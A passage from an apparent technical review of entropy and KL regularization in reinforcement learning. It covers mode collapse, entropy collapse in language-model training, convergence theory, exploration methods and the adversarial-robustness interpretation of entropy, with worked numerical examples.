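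Expected return is indifferent between two answers with the same reward. If training nevertheless drives out one of them, the cause must lie in how the policy changes along the way. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze this process in an ICML conference paper. They consider a softmax policy that chooses directly among outcomes and moves continuously in the direction that raises expected return fastest. For any two outcomes i and j,

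d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Two correct answers have the same a, which is positive as long as the model still makes mistakes. The more common answer therefore gets the larger push, and its lead grows.

The equation can be solved for the example above if the KL penalty is removed and the wrong answers are treated as one outcome. The ratio between the two correct answers starts at 9:1 and reaches 25:1 when accuracy is 50%, 73:1 at 90% and 238:1 at 99%. It keeps growing after that, but more and more slowly, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks as mistakes become rare.

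The collapse depends on the optimization algorithm and on any KL penalty, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling it a structural consequence of expected return, independent of the algorithm and of any entropy or KL term. The factor p in each push comes from ordinary gradient ascent on a softmax. The *natural gradient*, a method that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities, removes that factor, so two equally rewarded answers keep their ratio. A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also attributes the collapse to the update rule and proposes one that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement. A KL penalty changes the outcome too, because the best policy then has a ratio of 9:1 and training pulls the model back toward it. But the pull is proportional to α, and at α = 0.001 it may be too weak to matter.

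Their remedy, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. This cancels the factor p, so the outcomes' probabilities become proportional to their rewards. Two correct answers with rewards of 1 each get 50%, while rewards of 1 and 0.9 give 52.6% and 47.4%. In practice, the program estimates the probabilities from the answers it has sampled. If nine of ten answers are the common one and the tenth is the rarer one, each common answer's reward becomes 1/0.9 = 1.11 and the rarer answer's becomes 1/0.1 = 10, so each kind has a total reward of 10. A lower limit on the estimated probability prevents extremely large rewards.

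Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of tasks in which several hypotheses fit the same data and the program has a complete list of them. The table shows the percentage of valid hypotheses that each trained model found, averaged over five runs. FlowRL trains a model to match a distribution based on the rewards.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
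|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional reconstruction | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean rules for genetic data | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These large gains depend on the settings. On the causal task, the method found 43.9% of hypotheses with groups of 16 answers but only 25.6% with groups of 32 at the same lower limit on probabilities. Baseline results also vary between papers. On a molecule-generation task called SYNTH, at the stricter of two quality thresholds, inverse probability scaling found 1,580 good molecules on average and the standard method, REINVENT, found 418. GX-Chen and colleagues report 1,614 for REINVENT on a task with the same name and threshold, so the two papers' setups evidently differ.

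The designer must also define the outcomes. If the outcome of a mathematics problem is its final number, all correct solutions count as the same outcome, and the method doesn't encourage different ways of reaching it. In a grid with two equally good destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7, a policy trained using GRPO with an entropy term almost always went to the first. A policy trained with the scaled version kept visiting both but used only a few of the paths to each.

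When rewards aren't limited to 0 and 1, sampling answers in proportion to reward can also put most of the probability on mediocre ones. If one answer has a reward of 1 and a hundred have rewards of 0.1 each, the best answer gets only 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, of the probability.

### Other divergences and distribution matching

The usual penalty, D(π‖π_ref), is the *reverse* KL divergence. Swapping the two policies gives the *forward* KL divergence, D(π_ref‖π), which becomes very large if the model almost stops producing something that the reference often produces. Many researchers therefore expect it to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimum is

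π*(y) = απ_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarded answers again keep their reference ratio. In the earlier example, if the rarer correct answer earns 0.9, the odds in favor of the common one are as follows.

| Weight α | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24:1 | 99:1 |
| 0.001 | 2.4 × 10⁴⁴:1 | 10,000:1 |

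At a very small weight, the forward penalty reduces the rarer answer's share much less than the reverse penalty does, although a ratio of 10,000 to 1 is still a collapse for most purposes. At α = 0.1, it reduces that share more and also leaves 9% of the probability on wrong answers. The direction of the divergence alone therefore doesn't determine how much variety remains. It can also be hard to tell which direction a program uses. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that GRPO may have estimated the forward divergence by accident.

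*The Choice of Divergence* (2026), another ICLR paper, argues that researchers have largely neglected *f-divergences* other than the two KL divergences as a way to stop pass@k from falling. Any such penalty still needs a reference that already contains the variety.

*Distribution matching* trains the model toward a distribution that the designer chooses. A KL penalty does this with π* as the target, and MARA changes the target. Inverse probability scaling can also be understood this way, because its average update is the gradient of Σ r(o) ln p(o), the sum over outcomes o of reward times log probability. This sum is largest when the probabilities are proportional to the rewards. Distribution matching makes the designer's choice explicit, but the trained model may still not match the target. In the grid tests by Sinha and colleagues, FlowRL concentrated on one of several equally good regions,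 as GRPO did.

### Entropy collapse during training

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of training, token entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. A simple formula fit the results well:

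R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is performance, H is token entropy, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. Since exp(H) is the effective number of options for the next token, performance rises in a straight line as that number falls. The number can't go below 1, so performance can't exceed b − a. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) interprets a as the efficiency with which a model converts entropy into performance. With a = 0.2, for example, a fall from 1.5 effective tokens to 1.1 adds 0.08 to performance and leaves at most 0.02 still to gain.

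The formula describes training runs in which nothing kept entropy from falling, so it doesn't show that a model has to lose entropy to improve. Jin, Gao and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (preprint, November 2025). They used the model's entropy before training as a floor. When entropy was below the floor, the program applied an entropy bonus and increased its weight in small steps, and when entropy was above the floor, it switched the bonus off. Entropy fell at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the floor. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, kept rising and ended higher than in the run without the bonus, where entropy collapsed and accuracy soon leveled off.

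Entropy was a poor guide to performance overall. Jin and colleagues found that the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy over 64 attempts was −0.89 on a programming test, 0.63 on a test of following instructions, and between −0.15 and 0.42 on five mathematics tests. For pass@64, all five mathematics correlations were positive, between 0.13 and 0.59, which makes sense if variety helps mainly when the model has many attempts. Models with lower entropy also gave less varied responses and were more overconfident, assigning high probabilities to wrong answers as well as correct ones.

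Cui and colleagues also explain why entropy falls. Let z(v) be the *logit* of token v, the number that the softmax converts into its probability, and let Δz(v) be a small change in it. The resulting change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln π(v), Δz(v)),

where Cov is the covariance under the current policy. Entropy falls when training mainly raises tokens that are already likely or lowers tokens that are already rare. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, raising the likelier one's logit by 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.02 nats. Raising the other token's logit by 0.1 increases entropy by about the same amount. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, checked the approximation at 44 intervals in eleven training runs and found that it predicted the direction of the change in 42.

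*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, a preprint from May 2026, measures how individual tokens affect entropy and finds that under GRPO, the updates that lower entropy consistently outweigh those that raise it. Jin and colleagues attribute most of the fall in entropy to tokens in answers with positive advantages.

One cause of entropy collapse is *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how far each update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1, so the rule holds back promising rare tokens. In tests by Jin and colleagues, raising the upper limit from 20% to 28% prevented entropy collapse and increased entropy. Loosening the lower limit had the opposite effect, because it let training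 push unsuccessful rare tokens down further.

Too much entropy is also harmful. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied both limits and found that performance suffered both when entropy collapsed and when it grew without control. A highly random model rarely produces useful reasoning for training to reinforce. The theory of how clipping affects entropy is unsettled. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports observations that contradict one published estimate of the change in entropy, and questions whether entropy directly affects performance.

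Cui and colleagues act on the covariance directly. Their Clip-Cov method excludes some high-covariance tokens from the update. Their KL-Cov method penalizes departures from the policy that generated the answers, but only for the tokens with the highest covariance, which *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) sets at 0.02% of all tokens. On the *Recipe* page of verl, the training library they used, Cui and colleagues report average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

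These methods don't hold entropy at a fixed level, and they can fail. In one of the runs by Yu, Li and Wu, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% accuracy within 400 steps as its answers grew to the length limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical training experience, says that Clip-Cov slows some collapses but doesn't prevent them. In other runs, low entropy accompanied useful improvement, so the report advises judging entropy together with results on separate test problems.

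### Counting only correct or distinct solutions

Token entropy can rise because a model makes more varied errors or because it words the same solution in more ways. In the KL example, suppose there are 900 different wrong answers, all equally likely under the reference. The entropy of the whole answer then splits into three parts.

| Source of entropy (nats) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
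| Whether the answer is correct | 0.325 | 0.004 |
| Which correct answer | 0.033 | 0.325 |
| Which wrong answer | 6.122 | 0.003 |
| Total | 6.480 | 0.331 |

Total entropy falls by 95%, but the model keeps all its variety among correct answers, which still occur in a 9:1 ratio. This variety contributes more to the total than before because the model now answers correctly almost every time. Using an entropy bonus to restore the original total would mostly bring back errors.

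The table follows a formula from Yu, Li and Wu. They then group correct answers with valid reasoning by solution strategy, so the entropy of these answers is the entropy of the strategies plus the average entropy of the wordings within each strategy. A fall in wording entropy makes the writing more uniform, while a fall in strategy entropy removes ways of solving the problem. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) supports the distinction between errors and correct answers, finding that the early gains in training come from reducing entropy in incorrect answers.

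Yu, Li and Wu compared six training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Token entropy was higher in failed answers than in successful ones for all twelve trained models, but the models' ranking by entropy didn't match their ranking by accuracy. With a method called GTPO, entropy was close to zero after a quarter of training, but the models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test, on a single attempt. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the smaller GTPO model solved 85.6% of the problems at least once (its pass@64), compared with 92.8% for its base model. GTPO had the lowest pass@64 of the reported methods at both sizes.

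Every trained model with reportable results used a narrower range of correct strategies than its base model. The effective number of strategies fell to between 84% and 99.9% of its original value. Models that kept more of them tended to have higher pass@64, though this comparison covers only six models of one size and five of the other. The study is a November 2026 preprint that tested one model family with one training run per method, and it used an AI judge to decide whether the reasoning was valid.

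Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, another preprint from November 2026, put the distinction between correct and wrong answers into the training objective. Their *effective entropy* is

H_eff = −Σ r(y)π(y) ln π(y),

where r(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong answers contribute nothing, so the model can't raise the measure by making more varied mistakes. It still depends on accuracy as well as variety. In the KL example, effective entropy rises from 0.263 to 0.325 during training even though the mix of correct answers stays the same.

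VEPO adds effective entropy to the GRPO objective. In each update, a correct answer y gets an extra push proportional to −ln π(y) − 1, where π(y) is the model's probability of producing it, so less probable answers get a larger push. The method also favors longer correct answers, because each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a factor below 1. It does not distinguish a new strategy from unusual wording.

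Fu and colleagues compared VEPO with several alternatives on six mathematics tests. The table gives average accuracy followed by pass@32 for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Method | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.4% / 70.1% | 58.9% / 77.2% |
| With a standard entropy term | 48.7% / 69.5% | 59.2% / 76.9% |
| AEPO, with a changing entropy target | 48.5% / 70.7% | 59.3% / 78.1% |
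| Entropy-based advantages | 46.8% / 68.1% | 58.5% / 77.6% |
| VEPO | 50.6% / 71.6% | 61.1% / 78.5% |

The standard entropy term slightly raised accuracy and slightly lowered pass@32, the opposite of what would be expected from greater variety. The changing target did a little better than GRPO on both measures. The entropy-based advantages come from *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), which reported significant gains in pass@k. Here they lowered pass@32 for the smaller model and barely raised it for the larger one. VEPO did better than GRPO on both measures in each of three repeated training runs, raising accuracy by 1.9 to 2.4 percentage points.

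To check whether VEPO also increased the number of strategies, Fu and colleagues took 441 problems that both VEPO and GRPO had solved at least eight times and compared eight correct solutions per problem from each method. A program grouped the solutions by the similarity of their reasoning, using a threshold based on human judgments. VEPO averaged 2.68 strategies per problem and GRPO 2.31, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.50 for the difference. Higher accuracy can't explain the gain, because the comparison used the same number of correct solutions from both methods. It leaves out harder problems, where a model may have only one or two correct solutions to lose.

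## Checking whether the term serves exploration and learning

If an entropy term only aids exploration and learning, then once the agent has learned the task, a designer should be able to remove the term without making the agent worse. How designers treat the term at the end of training is therefore evidence of why they added it.

### The removal test

A designer can remove the term by lowering α to zero before training ends, so that the agent finishes by maximizing return alone. Or the designer can keep the term throughout training and then make the policy deterministic by always taking its most probable action or, for a Gaussian policy, its mean.

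For a single decision without a KL penalty, making the policy deterministic and lowering α to zero lead to the same action, because the softmax gives the best action the highest probability. Over a sequence of decisions, they can lead to different actions, because making the policy deterministic removes the randomness but not the effect of future entropy on which action is most probable. At the earlier fork, one action on the left earns 1 and ten on the right earn 0.8 each. At α = 0.1, the maximum-entropy agent usually goes right, so its deterministic version always goes right and earns 0.8. Lowering α to zero and continuing to train would raise the reward to 1. An agent with only an entropy bonus usually goes left, so its deterministic version also earns 1.

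Both methods are in current use. *OASIS* (2026), a navigation method for mobile robots, trains a policy with SAC, then freezes it and computes each action deterministically. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lowers PPO's entropy weight steadily to zero over the first quarter of training, to imitate a shift from exploring to exploiting. After that, all its agents maximize the same objective. *Generalizing soft actor-critic algorithms to discrete action spaces* (2024) includes a version of SAC that maximizes return alone, with α set to zero. SAC's ideal policy contains exp(Q/α), which is undefined at α = 0, so the paper proves the algorithm's theoretical results again for this case.

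Other designers keep the term but give it very little weight. In simulated control tasks, *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) compares PPO with an entropy weight of 0.001 to PPO with no entropy term. A term this weak barely changes the optimum unless the differences in return are very small, so any benefit probably comes from its effect on training. *Adaptive Grid Refinement for Optimal Feedback Control* (2026) tried several entropy weights for a PPO controller and found that a small weight, 0.01, made training more stable and performed better than the baseline setting.

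These choices suggest that many designers of controllers want randomness mainly during training. The maximum-entropy objective rewards it after training too. At α = 1, the meal-planning program still proposes pasta on 3.5% of evenings, although it already has the household's ratings and can learn nothing more about them this way. A designer who keeps α at 1 and uses the random policy therefore gives up reward for some purpose other than learning the ratings.

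A designer may also have reason to keep the term for exploration, because some agents still have to explore after training. In *The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover*, Zombori, Urban and Olšák (2021) trained a neural network to guide a program that searches for mathematical proofs. The network gives each possible next step a probability, and these probabilities determine how the program divides its search among steps it has explored little. On an unfamiliar problem, an overconfident network can send most of the search in one wrong direction. Their best system, trained with an entropy term, improved on the best previously published result by 17.4%, though it also used a new kind of network, so entropy may not account for the whole gain. In another test, they replaced the network's probabilities with random ones that kept its ranking of the steps and a suitable amount of entropy,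 and performance was only slightly weaker. Entropy remains useful after training in this case only because each new problem requires a new search.

### Continued sampling and a smoother problem

Researchers have proposed two ways an entropy term could help an agent learn. One is by keeping the agent trying alternatives. A policy-gradient method learns from the actions its current policy takes, so if the policy almost stops choosing an action after a few unlucky results, the agent gets little evidence that could correct the mistake. Eysenbach and Levine doubt that this justifies the term, because ordinary reinforcement learning can produce stochastic policies without it.

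The other explanation is that an entropy term makes the optimization landscape easier to climb. Each point in this landscape is a setting of the policy's parameters, and its height is the expected return. Training follows the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest ascent. The gradient gives almost no guidance on flat ground, and following it can leave the policy at the top of a small hill even if a higher one lies across a valley. Because an entropy term changes the landscape, it could help even an agent that computes the gradient perfectly and doesn't need to explore.

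Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, tested an entropy term in a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in one corner and can reach a larger reward by always going down or a smaller one by always going right. The program calculated the gradient exactly from the rules of the grid, but about 25% of random starting policies still ended at the smaller reward. None did when the program added an entropy term whose weight decreased during training.

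To find out why, they changed the parameters of a poor solution slightly in many random directions. No direction they sampled raised the plain objective, but many raised the objective with entropy. They also followed a straight line through the parameters from the poor solution to a good one, and found a steep valley in the expected return. When they added entropy to the objective and made the policies more random, the valley disappeared and the objective changed smoothly along the line, in some cases rising all the way.

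Ahmed and colleagues then trained three simulated robots with Gaussian policies, setting the standard deviation σ directly instead of adding an entropy term. They ran each setting five times and evaluated the learned policies with σ = 0. For Hopper and Walker, policies trained with more randomness ended with two to eight times the reward of those trained at σ = 0.1. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was ten times as large at σ = 1 as at σ = 0.1. The landscape's curvature also fluctuated less, which makes large steps safer. For the third robot, HalfCheetah, randomness had little effect on the curvature or the final reward. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they would have drawn different conclusions from Hopper and Walker alone. The robot experiments support acting randomly during training, but any other way of keeping σ large might work as well as an entropy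 term.

Eysenbach and Levine object that smoothing doesn't explain why solving the wrong problem should give a good solution to the original one. They are right that the optimum is different if α stays fixed. Decreasing α partly answers the objection, because the smooth problem then only provides a starting point for solving the original. But that starting point may be bad. Yu and colleagues' walking robot, for example, was still doing the splits long after α had become small.

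### How entropy affects the speed of convergence

The grid experiment showed that entropy can help when the gradient is exact, but not how much it can speed up learning. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves results about how fast a program learns when it stores a separate logit for every action in every state and computes the gradient exactly.

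One of their examples is a single decision among actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient for an action's logit is its probability times the difference between its reward and the current average reward. If the starting probabilities are 1%, 5% and 94%, the average reward is 0.149, so the best action's gradient is 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085 and the second action's is 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.0376. The second action gains probability faster because it started out more likely, as happens with equally correct answers in language-model training. The policy then takes more than 7,000 updates to stop favoring the second action. Starting from 5%, 1% and 94%, it is close to the best policy after 100 updates.

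An entropy term strengthens the gradient for a good action that has become rare. Suppose the policy gives the best action a probability of 0.1% and the second action almost all the rest. Without entropy, the best action's advantage over the average is about 0.10. At α = 0.1, the entropy bonus for its low probability raises this advantage to about 0.79, which makes its gradient about eight times as large.

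Mei and colleagues prove that without an entropy term, the gap between the policy's expected return and the best possible return shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates, and that the method they study can't achieve a faster rate. Cutting the gap to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many updates. With a fixed entropy term, the policy approaches the maximum-entropy optimum rather than the highest return. The gap to that optimum shrinks exponentially, so each further reduction to a tenth takes about the same number of updates.

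In practice, fast convergence conflicts with a high final reward. For a single decision, the proof guarantees that each update reduces the error in the logits by at least a fraction αηp_min. Here η is the learning rate, which can be at most 1/α, and p_min is the smallest action probability. The table applies this bound at the largest learning rate to the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, once the policy is close to its optimum.

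| α | Smallest probability | Updates that guarantee halving the error | Expected reward at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2% | 4 | 0.798 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033% | about 21,000 | 0.973 |

These are guarantees, and training may go faster. Even so, an exponential rate can be very slow if α is small.

Mei and colleagues also analyze switching the term off. For a single decision, they train with the entropy term until the best action is also the most probable, then remove it. They prove that the remaining gap to the highest reward then shrinks in proportion to 1/t and that a bad starting policy no longer slows this second stage. This is a precise example of Eysenbach and Levine's point that solving the smoother problem first can help with the original one. But the first stage can be long, because the bound on its length grows with e^(1/α), which is 2.7 at α = 1 and 22,026 at α = 0.1. Mei and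 colleagues leave open the question of gradually reducing the entropy term in problems with many states.

Later work strengthened the case against the plain gradient. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reviews a result that, for discount factors above 0.96, the plain method takes exponentially long or longer on some problems to bring the gap below a fixed size. The 1/t rate still holds, but its constant can be enormous. This again happens because the best action's probability gets close to zero. The review describes using a logarithmic barrier instead, a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. With the barrier, the number of updates needed grows much more slowly with the size of the problem. The theory therefore supports keeping probabilities away from zero while the agent learns, and an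 entropy term is one of several ways to do so.

### Learning without future entropy

Advocates of the maximum-entropy objective argue that counting future entropy helps exploration, because a policy is usually most random in states where it has had little training. Yu and colleagues tested this argument by comparing SAC with SACLite, their version of SAC with only an entropy bonus.

Earlier comparisons were small. As Yu and colleagues recount, Schulman and colleagues tried both forms on six Atari games and found that counting future entropy was "the same or possibly better". In another study, which used one game and a simple balancing task, future entropy helped only on the balancing task, and only at certain settings. Yu and colleagues compared SAC and SACLite on 26 control tasks, usually with nine runs of each method, and kept all other settings the same within a task.

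| Tasks | Effect of removing future entropy |
|---|---|
| Four robot-arm tasks | Much better at pushing a box and at picking one up |
| Two walking tasks, a lunar lander and a racing car | Consistently good results, and much faster learning on the easier walking task |
| Four locomotion tasks, including Hopper and Ant | No clear advantage for either version |
| Eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite | Much better on three, almost the same on five |
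| Six navigation tasks with a safety limit | Faster learning on four; on the other two, SAC struggled to learn and exceeded the limit |

On the DeepMind tasks, subtracting the average entropy did not help, so a shifting average can't explain SAC's worse results there. Yu and colleagues conclude that future entropy was drawing the agent away from the task. The 2025 experiments by Zhang and colleagues support this conclusion, since replacing soft values with plain ones in some states improved control of the vehicle and the quadrotor.

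These results suggest that most of the benefit to learning comes from randomness in the current choice. They don't show that agents can learn just as well without an entropy term, because SACLite still has one. A designer who wants the term only for learning can usually leave future entropy out, but one who wants the agent to seek situations with many good options has to keep it.

### Entropy and what the agent doesn't know

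An agent that explores well should try actions it knows little about and stop when it has learned enough. Entropy depends only on the action probabilities, which don't show how much the agent knows. Mei and colleagues therefore consider an entropy term an unsatisfactory solution to exploration, even though they find it useful for optimization.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) gives an example with N actions. The agent knows that the first action earns 1 and that all but one of the others earn 0.999. The remaining action either always earns 2 or always earns −2, and the agent considers both equally likely. An agent with many choices ahead should try this action once. If it earns 2, the agent has found the best action. If it earns −2, the agent has lost 3 compared with the first action and never needs to try it again.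 The average loss, or *regret*, is 1.5.

A softmax agent that uses expected rewards tries the unknown action too rarely before learning its reward, and keeps taking it after finding that it is bad. The agent initially values the action at 0, the average of 2 and −2. With ten actions, it tries the unknown one 3.9% of the time at α = 1 and about once in 196,000 choices at α = 0.1. Adding more actions worth 0.999 reduces the probability further, although they give the agent nothing new to learn. If the agent eventually tries the action and finds that it earns −2, the softmax at α = 1 still takes it 0.55% of the time, giving up 3 in reward each time.

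*Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933, bases exploration on the agent's uncertainty. Before each episode, the agent draws one possible version of the environment from its current beliefs and acts as well as possible in that version. In the example, it has an even chance of trying the unknown action in each episode until it has tried it once, and then it always takes the best action. Its average regret is 2, whatever the number of actions. The agent stops acting randomly when its uncertainty disappears, so the designer doesn't have to remove the randomness.

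*K-learning* keeps the softmax but takes uncertainty into account. For a single decision, the ordinary softmax applies the exponential to an action's average reward, so the unknown action gets a weight of exp(0) = 1. K-learning instead averages the exponential over the possible rewards, so the same action gets a weight of [exp(2/α) + exp(−2/α)]/2. The chance of a high reward then adds much more to the weight than the chance of a low one.

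| Actions | α | Softmax tries the unknown action | K-learning tries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.9% | 13.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.37% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0005% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.00005% | 99.1% |

Lowering the temperature makes the softmax avoid the unknown action but makes K-learning choose it almost every time. Once the agent knows the reward, there is no uncertainty left to average over, and K-learning gives the same probabilities as the softmax at that temperature. In problems with many states, K-learning adds a bonus to each action's expected reward. The bonus is inversely proportional to the number of times the agent has tried that action. K-learning also changes the temperature on a schedule.

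O'Donoghue and colleagues tested longer sequences in DeepSea, where an agent starts at the top left of a square grid with N rows. At each step it falls one row and moves left or right, and moving right carries a small penalty. The only positive reward is at the bottom right, so the agent must go right every time to reach it. An agent that chooses left or right with equal probability finds the reward on average once in 2ᴺ attempts, or about once in a million for 20 rows. Thompson sampling and K-learning continued to find the reward as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning did not. The same pattern appeared with small neural networks, where the first two methods used 20 networks to estimate the agent's uncertainty.

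Eysenbach and Levine mention that maximum-entropy learning can be viewed as a kind of Thompson sampling that uses exponentiated returns in place of beliefs. O'Donoghue and colleagues object that the resulting distribution over actions generally has little to do with how likely the agent should think each action is to be the best. An action with a low estimated return gets a low probability whether the agent has tried it a thousand times or never.

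O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that entropy-based methods can perform extremely well when exploration isn't the main difficulty and are often easy to implement with neural networks. Measuring a large network's uncertainty is much harder, and in 2020 they left open how well K-learning would work in large, complex problems.

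## Checking whether the term serves robustness

After training, an agent may face rewards or surroundings that differ from those it trained on. If random behavior protects it against such differences, a designer has a reason to keep the entropy term after training, whereas exploration is rarely a reason to do so. The theoretical case rests on the fact that, for a single decision, reward plus weighted entropy equals, up to a constant, the agent's expected reward when an imaginary adversary changes the rewards to hurt it as much as certain limits allow.

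### Entropy as a game against an adversary

Suppose the agent has n actions and has fixed its policy π. The adversary then picks a probability distribution q over the same actions and changes each reward from r(a) to

r′(a) = r(a) − α ln(n·q(a)).

A uniform q changes nothing. Any other q lowers the rewards of actions with q(a) above 1/n and raises the rest, so the adversary can't lower every reward at once. The agent's expected reward becomes

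Σ π(a)r(a) − α Σ π(a) ln q(a) − α ln n.

Only the middle term depends on q. It exceeds αH(π) by αD(π‖q), which is smallest, at zero, when q = π. The adversary therefore does most harm by copying the agent's own probabilities, and the worst case is

Σ π(a)r(a) + αH(π) − α ln n.

This is the entropy objective minus a constant, so the same policy maximizes both. The worst-case rewards are r(a) − α ln(n·π(a)), which are lower than the original rewards for actions the agent takes often and higher for actions it takes rarely. The worst-case rewards for the meal-planning program at α = 1 are as follows.

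| Dish | Original rating | Softmax probability | Adversary's change | Changed rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 8 | 70.5% | −0.750 | 7.250 |
| Soup | 7 | 25.9% | +0.250 | 7.250 |
| Pasta | 5 | 3.5% | +2.250 | 7.250 |

The changed ratings are equal because, as shown earlier, a dish's rating plus α times its surprise is the same for every dish at the optimum. With these ratings, the program would do just as well by proposing curry every night. It needs the mixture because the adversary would cut curry's rating further if the program always proposed curry.

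| Policy | Expected rating if the ratings are right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always curry | 8.000 | 6.901 |
| Softmax at α = 1 | 7.635 | 7.250 |
| 60/30/10 | 7.400 | 7.199 |
| Uniform | 6.667 | 6.667 |

The softmax works like an insurance policy with a premium of 0.365 rating points, and it raises the worst case by 0.349. However, the insurance covers only some changes. The limits on the adversary imply that the average rating of the three dishes can't fall, so they exclude a household that simply goes off curry. For changes outside the limits there is a weaker guarantee. If Δ(a) is the amount by which the reward of action a falls, then

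Σ π(a)r′(a) ≥ Σ π(a)r(a) − αD(π‖π_ref) − α ln Σ π_ref(a) exp(Δ(a)/α),

with a uniform reference in the entropy case. If curry's rating drops from 8 to 2 and nothing else changes, the guarantee for the softmax is 2.34. Its actual expected rating is 3.40, compared with 2 for a program that always proposes curry and 7 for one that notices the change and switches to soup.

Eysenbach and Levine proved the identity for whole runs in 2019, using α = 1 and leaving n out of the logarithm. On five-armed bandits (single decisions among five actions with noisy rewards), they found that an agent trained with the entropy term converged to the policy with the best worst-case reward. Without n, the adversary can only raise rewards, because −ln q(a) is never negative. Their later paper, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, therefore states that the method is not robust with respect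 to the reward it trains on. It also reports, as a surprising result, that raising the temperature shrinks the set of rewards the policy is protected against.

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) reaches the opposite conclusions by using a divergence from a reference policy instead of entropy. With a uniform reference, this puts n back into the formula. The original reward then belongs to the protected set, which grows with α. The guaranteed reward falls as the set grows.

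| α | Largest possible cut to one dish (α ln 3) | Guaranteed rating for the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 7.89 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 7.25 |
| 10 | 10.99 | 6.74 |

For a general KL penalty, π(a)/π_ref(a) replaces n·π(a), so the adversary lowers the reward of any action the policy takes more often than the reference does. Guarding against such an adversary is sensible in language-model training, where a faulty reward can make strange answers common. Brekelmans and colleagues show that at the optimum, the adversary's reduction in an action's reward equals the action's advantage, defined here as the action's value minus the soft value of the state.

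*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) generalizes the result to any objective that is a concave function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. In this version, the adversary may choose any reward but incurs a penalty for changing it. With an entropy term, the penalty grows exponentially with the size of the reward cut. For three dishes at α = 1, the penalty is 0.57 for lowering one rating by 1 point and 6.36 for lowering it by 3.

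They also prove that the resulting policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the worst-case reward, which they find striking. This supports the policy less than it seems to, because every policy is optimal for that reward, including the deterministic ones. With an entropy term, the worst-case reward has the form V(s) − γE[V(s′)], which makes every action in a state equally good.

### Repeated attempts at a hidden task

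Eysenbach and Levine give a second reason to randomize, which needs no adversary. An agent has to complete one of several tasks but doesn't know which, and it keeps trying until it succeeds. One of their examples is a physician who prescribes treatments for an unknown illness until the patient recovers. If the agent follows the same policy on every attempt and performs the right task with probability π(i), it needs 1/π(i) attempts on average. With a belief p(i) that task i is the right one, the expected number of attempts is

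Σ p(i)/π(i).

Minimizing with a Lagrange multiplier makes π(i) proportional to √p(i). Suppose there are four possible illnesses with probabilities of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Their square roots are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, so the physician should prescribe the corresponding treatments with probabilities of 56.25%, 18.75%, 18.75% and 6.25%.

| How the physician chooses | Expected number of attempts |
|---|---|
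| Always treats the most likely illness | Infinite |
| Uniformly at random | 4.00 |
| In proportion to belief | 4.00 |
| In proportion to the square root of belief | 2.56 |
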